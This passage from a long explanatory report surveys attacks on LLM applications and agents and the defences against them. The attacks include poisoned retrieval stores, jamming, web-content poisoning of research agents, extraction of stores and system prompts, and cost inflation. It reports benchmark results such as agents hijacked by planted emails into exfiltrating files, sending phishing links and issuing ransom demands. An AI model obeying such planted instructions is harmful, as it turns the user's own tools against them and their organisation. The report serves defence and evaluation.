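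After GPT-4 had reworded the questions, the planted documents still ranked in the top two about 80% of the time in most set-ups, so an attacker does not need the user's exact words. But Xian and colleagues measured only retrieval, the first of the two conditions, and Zou and colleagues' 3% result shows that planted documents can be retrieved often and still rarely produce a false answer. Xian and colleagues also argue that an attacker could add text to PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, because it is public. Anyone can read PubMed, but adding an abstract generally requires publishing a paper in a journal that it indexes.

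### Documents that stop the application answering

Some attackers want to stop the application from answering, which is known as jamming. A supplier with a poor safety record, for instance, might prefer that staff who ask about it get "I don't know". RSB includes three jamming attacks. The first plants an instruction to refuse, the second plants a passage written so that a model reading it declines to answer, and the third refines such a passage by trial and error. On NQ, they blocked answers to 85%, 87% and 59% of the target questions, respectively.

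Blocking is easier to prevent than a false answer. InstructRAG, a defence that tells the model to assess the passages and use its own knowledge if they don't help, cut those rates to 7%, 0% and 0%, but it lowered PoisonedRAG's rate only from 62% to 57%. Adding five correct passages per question also reduced blocking to 5% or less. A document that causes refusals usually contains no competing answer, so a model that finds the correct answer elsewhere is likely to give it.

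Other attacks make the application refuse every question that contains a trigger, such as a company's name, so the attacker does not need to know the questions. Two of these attacks were tested on NQ. When the application used cosine similarity, BadRAG succeeded 35% of the time and Phantom 0%. With the dot product, the rates were 81% and 97%. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product rewards long vectors, so an attacker can also raise a document's score by making its vector longer. A third attack, AgentPoison, reached 99% even with cosine similarity, but it designs its own trigger, and a user would have to type that exact string.

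### When the document store is the live web

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches and writes a report from the results. It has no fixed document store, and an outsider cannot predict its searches. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that an attacker can still poison the agent because the searches keep returning the same pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, through three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages came from sites where the public can post, mainly Reddit. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had such a page that appeared for two or more questions.

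The researchers posted nothing online. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine and added about 13 words, recommending an invented product, to the search engine's summary of one frequently returned page. If E means that the search returned the altered page and M that the report named the product, then:

$$\Pr(M)=\Pr(E)\times\Pr(M\mid E)$$

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the product when it did | Report named the product overall |
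|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract comes from the middle column of results. Across all runs, the attack worked between 20% and 40% of the time.

The thirteen planted words were prominent because they made up about a third of a typical altered search summary. In a harder test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, with a longer planted text at the end of up to three of them. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of the reports still named the product. The subject made a large difference. Agents that saw the altered page recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of cases, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

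After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of medical supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind. In response, the researchers asked one of the agents 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of its reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov chose the target pages by watching the agents' own searches, and they assumed that moderators would leave the post up and that search engines would index it. All the attacked systems used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers could not test commercial agents without polluting the web, but they did count the agents' citations. Sites open to public posting supplied 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of the citations from OpenAI's equivalent, so the two products may differ greatly in their exposure.

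Blocking eight such sites prevents the attack from using them, and in Co-STORM it lowered the average quality score of the reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand advice. People asking about restaurants often want that advice, but a company whose agent checks tax rules would probably not miss it.

### Filters, votes and masks

RSB compared seven defences for fixed stores. These are its results on NQ, where the undefended application answered 82% of the PoisonedRAG target questions correctly before any attack:

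| Defence | How it works | False answers under PoisonedRAG | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | Refusals under the second jamming attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 27% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 62% | 25% | 97% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds improbable | 60% | 27% | 88% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusually long vectors | 61% | 27% | 87% |
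| InstructRAG | Has the model judge the passages and fall back on its own knowledge | 57% | 39% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model already knows | 58% | 39% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 43% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious clusters of passages, then also uses the model's own knowledge | 5% | 68% | 1% |

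The perplexity filter fails because language models can write false text fluently. In the web study, the planted text was more fluent than real Reddit posts, so the filter would have removed the real posts first. Screening each page with a language model instead would have raised the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if it screened only pages open to public posting.

RobustRAG needs a separate model call for every passage, and it depends on most passages being unpoisoned. That condition isn't met in the clerk's example, where four of the five passages are planted.

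TrustRAG is the most effective defence, but it often discards all the retrieved passages even when none are poisoned. The model then has to answer from memory, which can work for well-known facts, such as who wrote a famous novel, but not for the contents of a private document, such as a company's finance manual. In most of RSB's tests, TrustRAG's accuracy was more than 20 points below that of an ordinary application not under attack.

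*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes defences meant to stop planted documents during the search, without extra calls to the large model. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, computes a vector for each fragment, and averages the vectors in every possible combination of a given size. It searches once for each combination and keeps the documents that come up most often. If the text that makes a planted document rank highly is in one fragment, averaging dilutes its effect. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations, so the application would store and search ten times as many vectors.

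RAGMask starts with more candidates than it needs. It hides a short stretch of each one at a time, recomputes the score, and deletes any stretch whose absence makes the score drop sharply. Then it ranks the candidates again. With ten candidates of 200 tokens each and ten tokens hidden at a time, it has to compute 200 extra vectors for every question.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both methods reduced attack success across two datasets, four attacks and four embedding models, while the application could still find the right documents. They tested whether text added to randomly chosen, irrelevant documents could make the application retrieve them. Both defences assume that a small part of a poisoned document is mostly responsible for its retrieval. A false page about supplier bank details is relevant throughout, so it may have no such part to dilute or delete.

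Pathmanathan and colleagues also built a stronger attack, AdvRAGgen, which trains a language model to reword a planted document so that it ranks highly without copying the question. They report that the defences held, but they trained AdvRAGgen on feedback from the embedding model, not from the defences, so the attack was not fully adaptive. They argue that an attacker who adapted to RAGPart would need fragments with unusually long vectors, which a company could detect. That argument applies if one fragment has to outweigh the rest, but not if every fragment is on topic.

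Xian and colleagues' defence looks for documents whose vectors are unusually far from those of honest documents, using a distance that accounts for how the honest vectors are spread out. It detected nearly all of their planted documents and those of other published attacks. Those attacks have a recognisable structure, often a question with other text attached. A fraudulent document that imitates the company's own memos would be much harder to detect.

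### Checking where a passage came from

A company can also judge a passage by its source, regardless of its content. A provenance check records who wrote and approved each document, and the orchestrator applies a rule based on that record. For questions about payments, for example, it might pass on only documents that the finance director has approved. This control is deterministic, so an attacker cannot get around it by changing a document's wording.

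The rule takes staff time and keeps useful but unapproved documents out of the answers. It also fails if the fraudster takes over the finance director's account, or if the director approves a supplier's PDF without reading it closely. On the open web, a list of trusted sites is too coarse, because the planted comment sits on the same page as honest ones. Lu and colleagues list provenance checks among the defences researchers still need to test against attacks like theirs.

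Tracing starts from a wrong answer and looks for the passages that caused it, so that the company can delete them. Lu and colleagues mention two such systems, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, but did not test them. The simplest approach would be to remove each passage in turn and ask again, which takes one model call per passage. This finds a single planted page, but in the clerk's example it would probably find nothing, because removing one planted page leaves three others that make the same claim. An investigator would have to remove passages in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Tracing also begins only after someone has noticed the wrong answer, and by then the clerk may already have paid the fraudster.

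### Known questions, public facts and write access

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows the target questions. This is reasonable for a routine question like the clerk's, which anyone who has worked in accounts could guess, and the medical study suggests that a close paraphrase is enough. The assumption is less reasonable for a long conversation. In RSB, attacks succeeded less often when the application rewrote each question using the earlier turns, because the planted texts no longer matched as well. Some researchers now drop the assumption. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, studies planted material that does not depend on a particular question.

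The question sets are also public, and many of the answers are well-known facts. A model may have learned the right answer in training and give it despite the planted text. This makes the attack look weaker, and InstructRAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG look stronger, than they would on private documents. Testing on a company's own procedures would remove both effects, but none of these experiments used such documents.

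The largest gap concerns who can write to the document store. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which helps in assessing a chatbot built on Wikipedia but not one built on a finance folder. Lu and colleagues exclude the question from their study. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov consider it often unrealistic to assume, as is usual, that attackers can write to private or curated stores.

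An attack success rate therefore measures how often an attack works once a planted document is in the store. To estimate the overall risk, a company would multiply that rate by the chance of the document getting in, just as the web study multiplied by the chance that the search returned the altered page. If one attempt in 50 gets a page into the finance folder and 62% of those pages produce the false answer, the attack works about 1.2% of the time. If anyone on the staff can edit the folder, a dishonest employee's attack works 62% of the time.

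## Misuse by an application's own users: extraction, overload and unsafe output

An employee who cannot edit any documents can still attack the company's chatbot by typing into it, and any visitor can do the same to a similar chatbot on the company's public website. These users might extract text that the application should withhold, run up its costs, or obtain output that damages another system or commits the company to something.

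Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted leaks by where the data escapes: the original files, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answers or the users' own questions. Companies can easily overlook leaks from users' questions. If an application stores questions and reuses old answers, a clerk's question about a colleague's sick leave may turn up in someone else's conversation. Of the papers reviewed, 56% present attacks, 36% focus on protection, and very few test a live system.

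### Copying the document store by asking questions

To copy a document store through the input box, an attacker needs each query to steer the search towards passages they have not yet seen and get the model to repeat them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks that differ mainly in how they steer the search.

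Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, automated the steering with a program that alters passages it has already extracted. An embedding model on the attacker's computer checks that each altered passage differs in meaning from everything collected so far, so the next search is likely to return something new. They ran the program against five test applications with 1,000 documents each, then added a guardrail and ran it again.

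| Answering model | Documents | Queries to recover half | Recovered by the end | Recovered despite the guardrail | Queries the guardrail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Biomedical texts | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | Wikipedia | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Neural Bridge RAG dataset | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | COVID-19 research | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
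| Llama 3.1 8B | Scientific papers | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

The program could send 2,000 queries to the first three applications and 1,000 to the other two. A document counted as recovered if the extracted text scored above 0.5 on a measure of shared word order, so some copies were incomplete. The guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a general filter for harmful content. A filter built to spot copying might have blocked more.

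If the number of queries grew in proportion to the size of the store, copying half of 30,000 documents would take about 6,000 to 30,000 queries. A user limited to 30 questions an hour would have to ask questions non-stop for 9 to 42 days, which would give the company time to notice.

A stronger model is not necessarily safer than these small ones. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more of the retrieved text than two small open models, apparently because they follow instructions better. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted 35% of the data in a store behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where earlier attacks had obtained nothing. Newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the result shows that a 0% score against a weak attack is little evidence of security.

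Qi and colleagues also tested defences. Most of the attacks openly asked for copies, and a filter that rejected suspicious questions stopped them, but it missed the one attack that asked natural-sounding questions. The most effective defence was a minimum similarity score, which lets the model see only passages that closely match the question. At a minimum of 0.5 or more, almost no attack retrieved anything, but ordinary searches also missed many relevant passages.

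Preventing word-for-word copying is not enough either, because a competitor who wants a company's prices, for example, does not need the original sentences. The attack in *Connect the Dots* (2026) sends ordinary questions, maps the people, things and relationships in the answers, and uses the map to choose its next questions. It covered 66.8% of a store on average with 1,000 queries. When Coşğun and colleagues ran it, its queries reached 38% to 84% of the documents, but the answers closely reproduced no more than 1% of them. Xu and colleagues warn that studies measure leakage in incompatible units, so readers cannot rank the attacks by severity from their published figures.

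### Checking permissions before the search

All these defences start from a search of the whole store. A company can instead limit each search to documents the user may read. Suppose the personnel files share a store with the staff handbook, and an employee asks what her manager earns. The application keeps the three highest-scoring passages, and the scores here are invented:

| Passage | Who may read it | Score | Model decides what to reveal | Filter after the search | Filter before the search |
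|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll: the manager's salary | Personnel staff | 0.94 | Reaches the model | Removed | Not searched |
| Payroll: the department's total | Personnel staff | 0.90 | Reaches the model | Removed | Not searched |
| Handbook: pay bands | Everyone | 0.84 | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Reaches the model |
| Handbook: pay review dates | Everyone | 0.79 | Ranked too low | Ranked too low | Reaches the model |
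| Handbook: payslip questions | Everyone | 0.73 | Ranked too low | Ranked too low | Reaches the model |

If the system prompt only tells the model not to reveal salaries, the model still receives the figure. The employee could then extract it through yes-or-no questions, as Glukhov and colleagues showed. Filtering after the search protects the salary but leaves the model with one passage instead of three. The employee gets a poorer answer, which may also hint that restricted documents exist.

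Filtering before the search avoids both problems. If D is the store and A(d) is the set of people who may read passage d, the application answers question q from user u with:

$$R(q,u)=\text{top}_k\,\{\,d\in D : u\in A(d)\,\}$$

Here top-k means the k passages that score highest against q. This control is deterministic and keeps the payroll figure out of the model's input.

An annex to the Japanese ministry's guidelines suggests attaching a tag, such as a department or minimum rank, to each vector and comparing the tag with the user's login session. The identity has to come from the session because a user can type any job title into the chat. When someone leaves the personnel department or restricts a file, the application also has to apply the change to the copied passages.

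Permission checks are long established in computer security, but Bodea and colleagues found that RAG researchers propose them far more often than they test them thoroughly. Access control for stored files scored 0.65 for attention and 0.17 for maturity on relative scales from 0 to 1. The maturity score depends on whether studies publish code, use several datasets and discuss deployment costs. Researchers have also given much less attention to leaks between colleagues than to removing personal details from documents.

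Faulty permissions can leak documents without the model's involvement. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions and files. When one of these GPTs searched its files, OpenAI's server sent the full text of the files it found to the user's browser, where anyone monitoring the connection could read it. This exposed 55% of the files in the GPTs they tested. A separate gap in the permission check let the researchers download original files from 284 of 296 GPTs that had a tool for running code, and from none of 154 that did not. OpenAI acknowledged the flaws after the researchers reported them.

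Permissions cannot separate users who all have the same rights, such as visitors to a public website. The owner of a public chatbot should assume that visitors can obtain anything in the chatbot's data store, and should leave out anything that should not be public.

### Finding out whether a document exists

The mere presence of a document in the store can be confidential. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) gives patient records and contracts as examples. Researchers call testing whether a particular document is in the store "membership inference". For example, an employee who suspects that the company has drafted a redundancy agreement for a colleague, and has a good idea of what it says, might try to confirm that it exists.

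Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked an application 30 natural-sounding questions per document, chosen so that it could answer them only if it held that document. The test cost less than $0.02 per document, and simple detectors flagged earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as this one. *Five Queries Are Enough* reduces the number of questions to five.

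Naseh and colleagues' attack detected about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks, with false alarms held to 1%. The reliability of a detection depends on how likely the document already was to be in the store. Suppose an attack detects half of all stored documents at that false-alarm rate. An employee who tests 1,000 possible documents, only 10 of which are in the store, can expect 5 correct detections and about 10 false alarms. But if the employee tests only the redundancy agreement, which they think has an even chance of existing, a detection raises that chance to 98%.

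*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that looks for questions unusually similar to just one document and then hides that document. The paper reports that this confuses attackers while keeping the application useful. However, a clerk's question that quotes a sentence from a contract also closely matches one document, so a company would need to check how often the defence hides documents from people entitled to see them. Permission checks avoid this problem for an internal chatbot, because a search that excludes the personnel files gives the same answers whether or not those files contain a particular agreement.

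### Rebuilding text from stolen vectors

Someone who breaks into a badly configured vector database gets long lists of numbers, which look meaningless. Bodea and colleagues warn against relying on that appearance. Given a stolen vector **v** and the embedding model E, an attacker can search for the text whose own vector is closest to it:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\ \cos\big(E(x),\mathbf{v}\big)$$

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding vector. The model guesses the text, converts the guess into a vector, compares that with the stolen vector and revises the guess, repeating the process to improve the match. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer texts, and passages in a document store usually have at least 100 tokens, but partial recovery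 may still give a thief the details they need, such as a name and a diagnosis.

Vector inversion is a new kind of attack, but a thief often doesn't need it because many databases store the original passage next to its vector. Bodea and colleagues found no research on protecting those stored passages. A company should restrict access to the vectors and the passages as carefully as it restricts access to the original files.

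### Obtaining the system prompt

An attacker who obtains a system prompt can learn how a product works and which restrictions to get around. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that tries different ways of extracting the prompt in conversation and favours those that have worked before. They report success against all 41 commercial models they tested, but they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts gave similar answers. Only 2% of the results were word for word, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as honesty.

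Similar answers can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through an API, a connection for programmers, where a model may have no system prompt to reveal. Its answers could instead describe how its developer trained it.

The test on four models with known prompts is more informative. Without protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.72 to the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. Telling the models not to reveal the prompt lowered the average only to 0.68, and describing known attacks in detail lowered it to 0.59. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the similarity.

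Similarity scores can also be misleading. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared an instruction to read a user's calendar with two rewordings. One reversed the meaning by telling the agent to refuse, yet scored 84 out of 100 for shared wording, while a correct paraphrase scored 27. A measure meant to capture meaning also gave the wrong version a higher score, 97 to 87.

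Li and colleagues found that an existing prompt extraction attack became less accurate as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. It was also less accurate when users saw only the final answer. They then built an attack that recovers a long prompt section by section. It outperformed earlier methods on both chatbots and agents, so a prompt's length offers limited protection.

An application may output its system prompt when a user asks for it. A company can make such a leak less harmful by following the ministry's advice to keep passwords, access keys and database names out of the prompt.

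### Running up the bill

Developers usually charge by the token, and output costs more than input. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a routine question to the company's chatbot, with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, costs about 2 cents:

$$\frac{3{,}000\times \$5+300\times \$25}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$0.0225$$

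A hostile user could paste in enough text to bring the input to 150,000 tokens and ask for an answer of 10,000 tokens. That request costs $1.00, or 44 times as much. A script that sent one every ten seconds for eight hours would make 2,880 requests. Limits on length and frequency change the total considerably:

| Limits | Cost per request | Requests in eight hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 2,880 | $2,880 |
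| 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens | $0.0375 | 2,880 | $108 |
| 30 requests an hour | $1.00 | 240 | $240 |
| Both | $0.0375 | 240 | $9 |

The ministry's annex recommends limiting the length of both inputs and outputs, but the clerk can then no longer paste in a long contract and ask for a summary. Limits on each user's requests also do little to protect a public website where an attacker can open many accounts.

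A spending budget caps the loss. But if the whole company shares a budget of $50 a day, an attacker can use it up early in the morning and leave everyone without the chatbot for the rest of the day. Giving each employee a separate budget limits the damage to one account.

Agents can cost far more per request, because each call to the model usually includes the results of all the earlier calls. If the first input has b tokens and each tool result adds a tokens, then n calls use this many input tokens:

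$$nb+a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With b = 3,000 and a = 2,000, ten calls use 120,000 tokens and cost $0.60 before output. Fifty calls use 2.6 million tokens and cost $13, so five times as many calls cost almost 22 times as much. Some developers charge less for repeated text, but the bill still grows faster than the number of calls.

A loop like this can begin without an attacker, for example when a tool keeps returning an error and the model keeps retrying. A limit on users' requests counts the whole loop as one request, so the orchestrator needs its own limit on calls or tokens. The ministry's sample system prompt includes a rule against endless operations, but the orchestrator's limit works even if the model doesn't follow that rule.

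An attacker can overload a language model service without the heavy traffic that older flooding attacks rely on, because one short sentence can request a very long answer or start a long series of tool calls.

### Output that other software runs or displays

Programmers traditionally wrote the database commands their programs could send, but some applications now let the model write them. Suppose the company's staff can ask about invoices, and the model turns each question into an SQL command that the orchestrator runs. An employee could ask to see every supplier's bank details or to delete all invoices. If the orchestrator's account has permission, the database will run the resulting command.

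Parameterised queries help only when a programmer writes the command and the model supplies just a value, such as an invoice number. If the model writes the whole command, the command's structure is as untrustworthy as its values. The ministry recommends giving the orchestrator a read-only database account and restricting which rows each user can see. For other tools, it suggests checking that the model has used only permitted settings and values.

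The annex also recommends using more than one method to filter dangerous requests, because lists of forbidden phrases are fast but may miss new attacks, and guardrail models can make mistakes. When the filters fail, the orchestrator's permissions determine how much damage a request can do. For example, a command to erase a server will work only if the orchestrator runs as an administrator rather than under an ordinary account.

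If a website inserts the model's answer into a page without checking it, the browser may treat part of the answer as code and run it. A user who causes this in their own browser mostly harms themselves. But if a support worker later opens the saved conversation, the code runs with that worker's login and may be able to read other customers' records.

Web developers call this cross-site scripting and usually prevent it by converting special characters so that the browser displays them as text. This also works on a model's output because a browser, unlike a language model, has fixed rules for separating text from code.

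Code written by a model also needs to run in isolation, usually in a sandbox, a restricted area with no access to the rest of the server. But a sandbox does not protect the files the company puts inside it, as the custom GPTs showed.

These faults all predate language models, and the database and the browser still work the same way. But a developer who would never run a stranger's text directly may trust it after a model has rewritten it.

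### Promises the company did not intend

An answer can cause trouble even if no software runs it. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell a new SUV for one dollar. The dealership took the chatbot down, and no sale followed.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

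Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

The ruling does not mean the one-dollar sale would stand. Moffatt honestly relied on a plausible answer, whereas someone who manipulates a chatbot into an absurd offer would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on it. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

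Companies were already responsible for careless statements by their staff. Nobody at the company writes or approves a chatbot's statements, and a customer can keep rewording a request until it produces a better offer. A company can reduce the risk by having ordinary code supply prices and refund terms from its records, and telling customers that no offer counts until the order system or an employee confirms it.

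## Experiments on prompt injection, trained resistance and filters

Early work on prompt injection dealt with text that users typed. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, the researchers placed a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article on a mock search engine running GPT-4. The instruction made the model look up a second page with further instructions, so the article needed to contain very little of the attack. In another, they encoded the instructions, and the model decoded and followed them. They also hid instructions in an image. These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work, but measuring how often they work, and against which defences, required a different kind of experiment.

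### A mock office with planted instructions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) introduced a test that many later studies use or extend. An agent works in one of four simulated settings: a bank, a travel-booking service, a team chat, or an office with email, a calendar and cloud files. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's task. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the calendar to an outside server. The planted text is placed within realistic content, where text from outsiders would naturally appear (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

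When the agent finishes, ordinary code rather than a language model checks the simulated office to see whether a particular email was sent or a particular sum was moved. The usefulness score (U) is the share of scenarios in which the agent completed the user's task, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share in which it completed the attacker's. An agent can do both in the same scenario, for example by writing a good summary and also sending the calendar to the attacker. The clerk who asked for the summary will see nothing wrong.

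An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but its usefulness score shows that the defence has disabled it. An agent could also block attacks by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document, including those in the finance manual that the clerk asked it to follow. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, alongside AgentDojo. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores all such instructions scores lower.

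AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's task as an ordinary user request, to check whether the agent can do it. If it can't, its failure to do the task under attack may show only a lack of skill, not resistance to the attack.

The 2024 release had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and the version described in 2026 has more than 900 pairings. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks were relatively simple.

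### From 11% to 81% with the same model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a US government evaluation from January 2025 that showed how much the result depends on the attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran AgentDojo on agents powered by the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time.

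CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks for this model. They developed them on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The earlier 11%, for the same model, had mostly shown that it resisted old attacks. The new attacks also worked in the bank, the travel service and the team chat, so a real attacker may not need to know much about how a company has set up its agent.

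CAISI also added more serious tasks for the attacker and found that the agent frequently complied with malicious instructions, such as to download and run an untrusted program, to send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or to email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

The average success rate across five of the attacker's tasks was 57%, but success and harm varied greatly between tasks. The tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger and a long sequence in which the agent emailed out the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and sent a ransom demand. Running a malicious program was especially worrying because it succeeded often and could lead to many other attacks. Large-scale file theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a stray email.

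An average attack success rate can mislead because it ignores how much damage each attack does. Suppose an attack that sends a harmless email succeeds in 90% of attempts and costs the company $10 each time, while one that steals files succeeds in 10% of attempts and costs $50,000. The expected loss per attempt is $9 for the email and $5,000 for the theft. Halving the email rate would lower the average success rate of the two attacks by 22.5 percentage points but save only $4.50 per attempt, while halving the theft rate would lower the average by 2.5 points and save $2,500 per attempt.

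A model's output also varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, which suggests that at least one of the tasks remained difficult. The 57% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can get only one email in front of the agent, while 80% is closer for one who can keep writing to the same mailbox.

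### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt first, the user's words second and text from a tool last. In a typical training example, a clerk asks for a summary, an email orders the agent to forward files, and training rewards the model for writing the summary. Other examples need to contain instructions that the model should follow, or it will learn to ignore documents altogether. A request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists instruction hierarchies among the novel approaches to agent security.

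People can write only so many conflicts by hand, so OpenAI also trains a language model, GPT-Red, to find attacks, rewarding it when they succeed. Describing a similar attacker for its browser agent, OpenAI says that a realistic attack, such as a bank transfer, can take many steps, with no sign of whether it worked until the end. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, works well with such delayed signals.

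The developer trains the defending model on the attacks, and the attacker then has to find new ones. In simplified form, the developer is trying to solve:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{a}\ \text{ASR}(\theta,a)-\lambda\,U(\theta)\Big]$$

Here θ is the defending model's weights, a is an attack, and λ is how much the developer values usefulness. The attacker looks for the attack that succeeds most often, and the developer adjusts the weights to make that attack fail without making the model much less useful. But no real attacker can search every possible text, so training hardens the model against the attacks that the automated attacker finds and similar ones, and a different kind of attack may still succeed.

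### Marking the text that came from outside

A provider that cannot retrain the model can still label untrusted text. The simplest method is to put a delimiter at each end of an email and tell the model that nothing in between is an instruction. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can make the email appear to end early, so the provider can generate a random one for each request.

Other methods mark the whole text, for instance by inserting an unusual character between the words or by encoding the email. The provider can also repeat the clerk's request after the email, so that the last instruction in the model's input is legitimate.

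These methods are easy to apply, but they all depend on the model treating marked text as the provider intended. Greshake and colleagues, for example, used encoding to disguise an attack, while a provider uses it to signal that a text came from outside. In both cases the model has to decode the text to do its task, and it may then follow any instructions it finds there.

### Detectors and false alarms

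A detector is a guardrail model that scores how much each incoming text looks like an injection. The orchestrator blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail, which is far more common than attacks.

If π is the share of texts that contain an attack, t the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of innocent texts that set it off, the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

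$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the company's agent reads 100,000 texts a month, 10 of which contain an injection, and the detector catches 9 of those 10. All the numbers here, including those in the table, are invented.

| Innocent texts that set off the detector | False alarms a month | Real attacks caught | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
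| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The detector in the top row is 99% accurate, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the same mail.

If the agent pauses at every alarm for the clerk to decide what to do, the clerk sees about 111 false alarms for each real attack and will probably start approving the flagged texts without reading them. If the orchestrator silently blocks those texts instead, genuine invoices go missing. Business email is also hard to screen because it contains many innocent instructions, such as a request to forward an attachment to accounts.

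False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads 50 innocent texts to prepare each report, and each text has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, about 40% of its reports will involve at least one false alarm. At a 0.1% chance per text, about 5% will. A false alarm rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may therefore make an agent that reads many texts unusable.

*StepGuard* places its guard model just before each tool call. This makes attacks easier to detect because the guard can compare the user's request with what the agent is about to do. For example, a clerk may have asked for a summary when the agent is about to send the calendar to a stranger. The guard can still block legitimate actions, so the paper measures completed tasks as well as attack success. Attackers can also try to mislead the guard, which is one reason to enforce some rules with ordinary code instead.

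### Attacks that adapt to the defence

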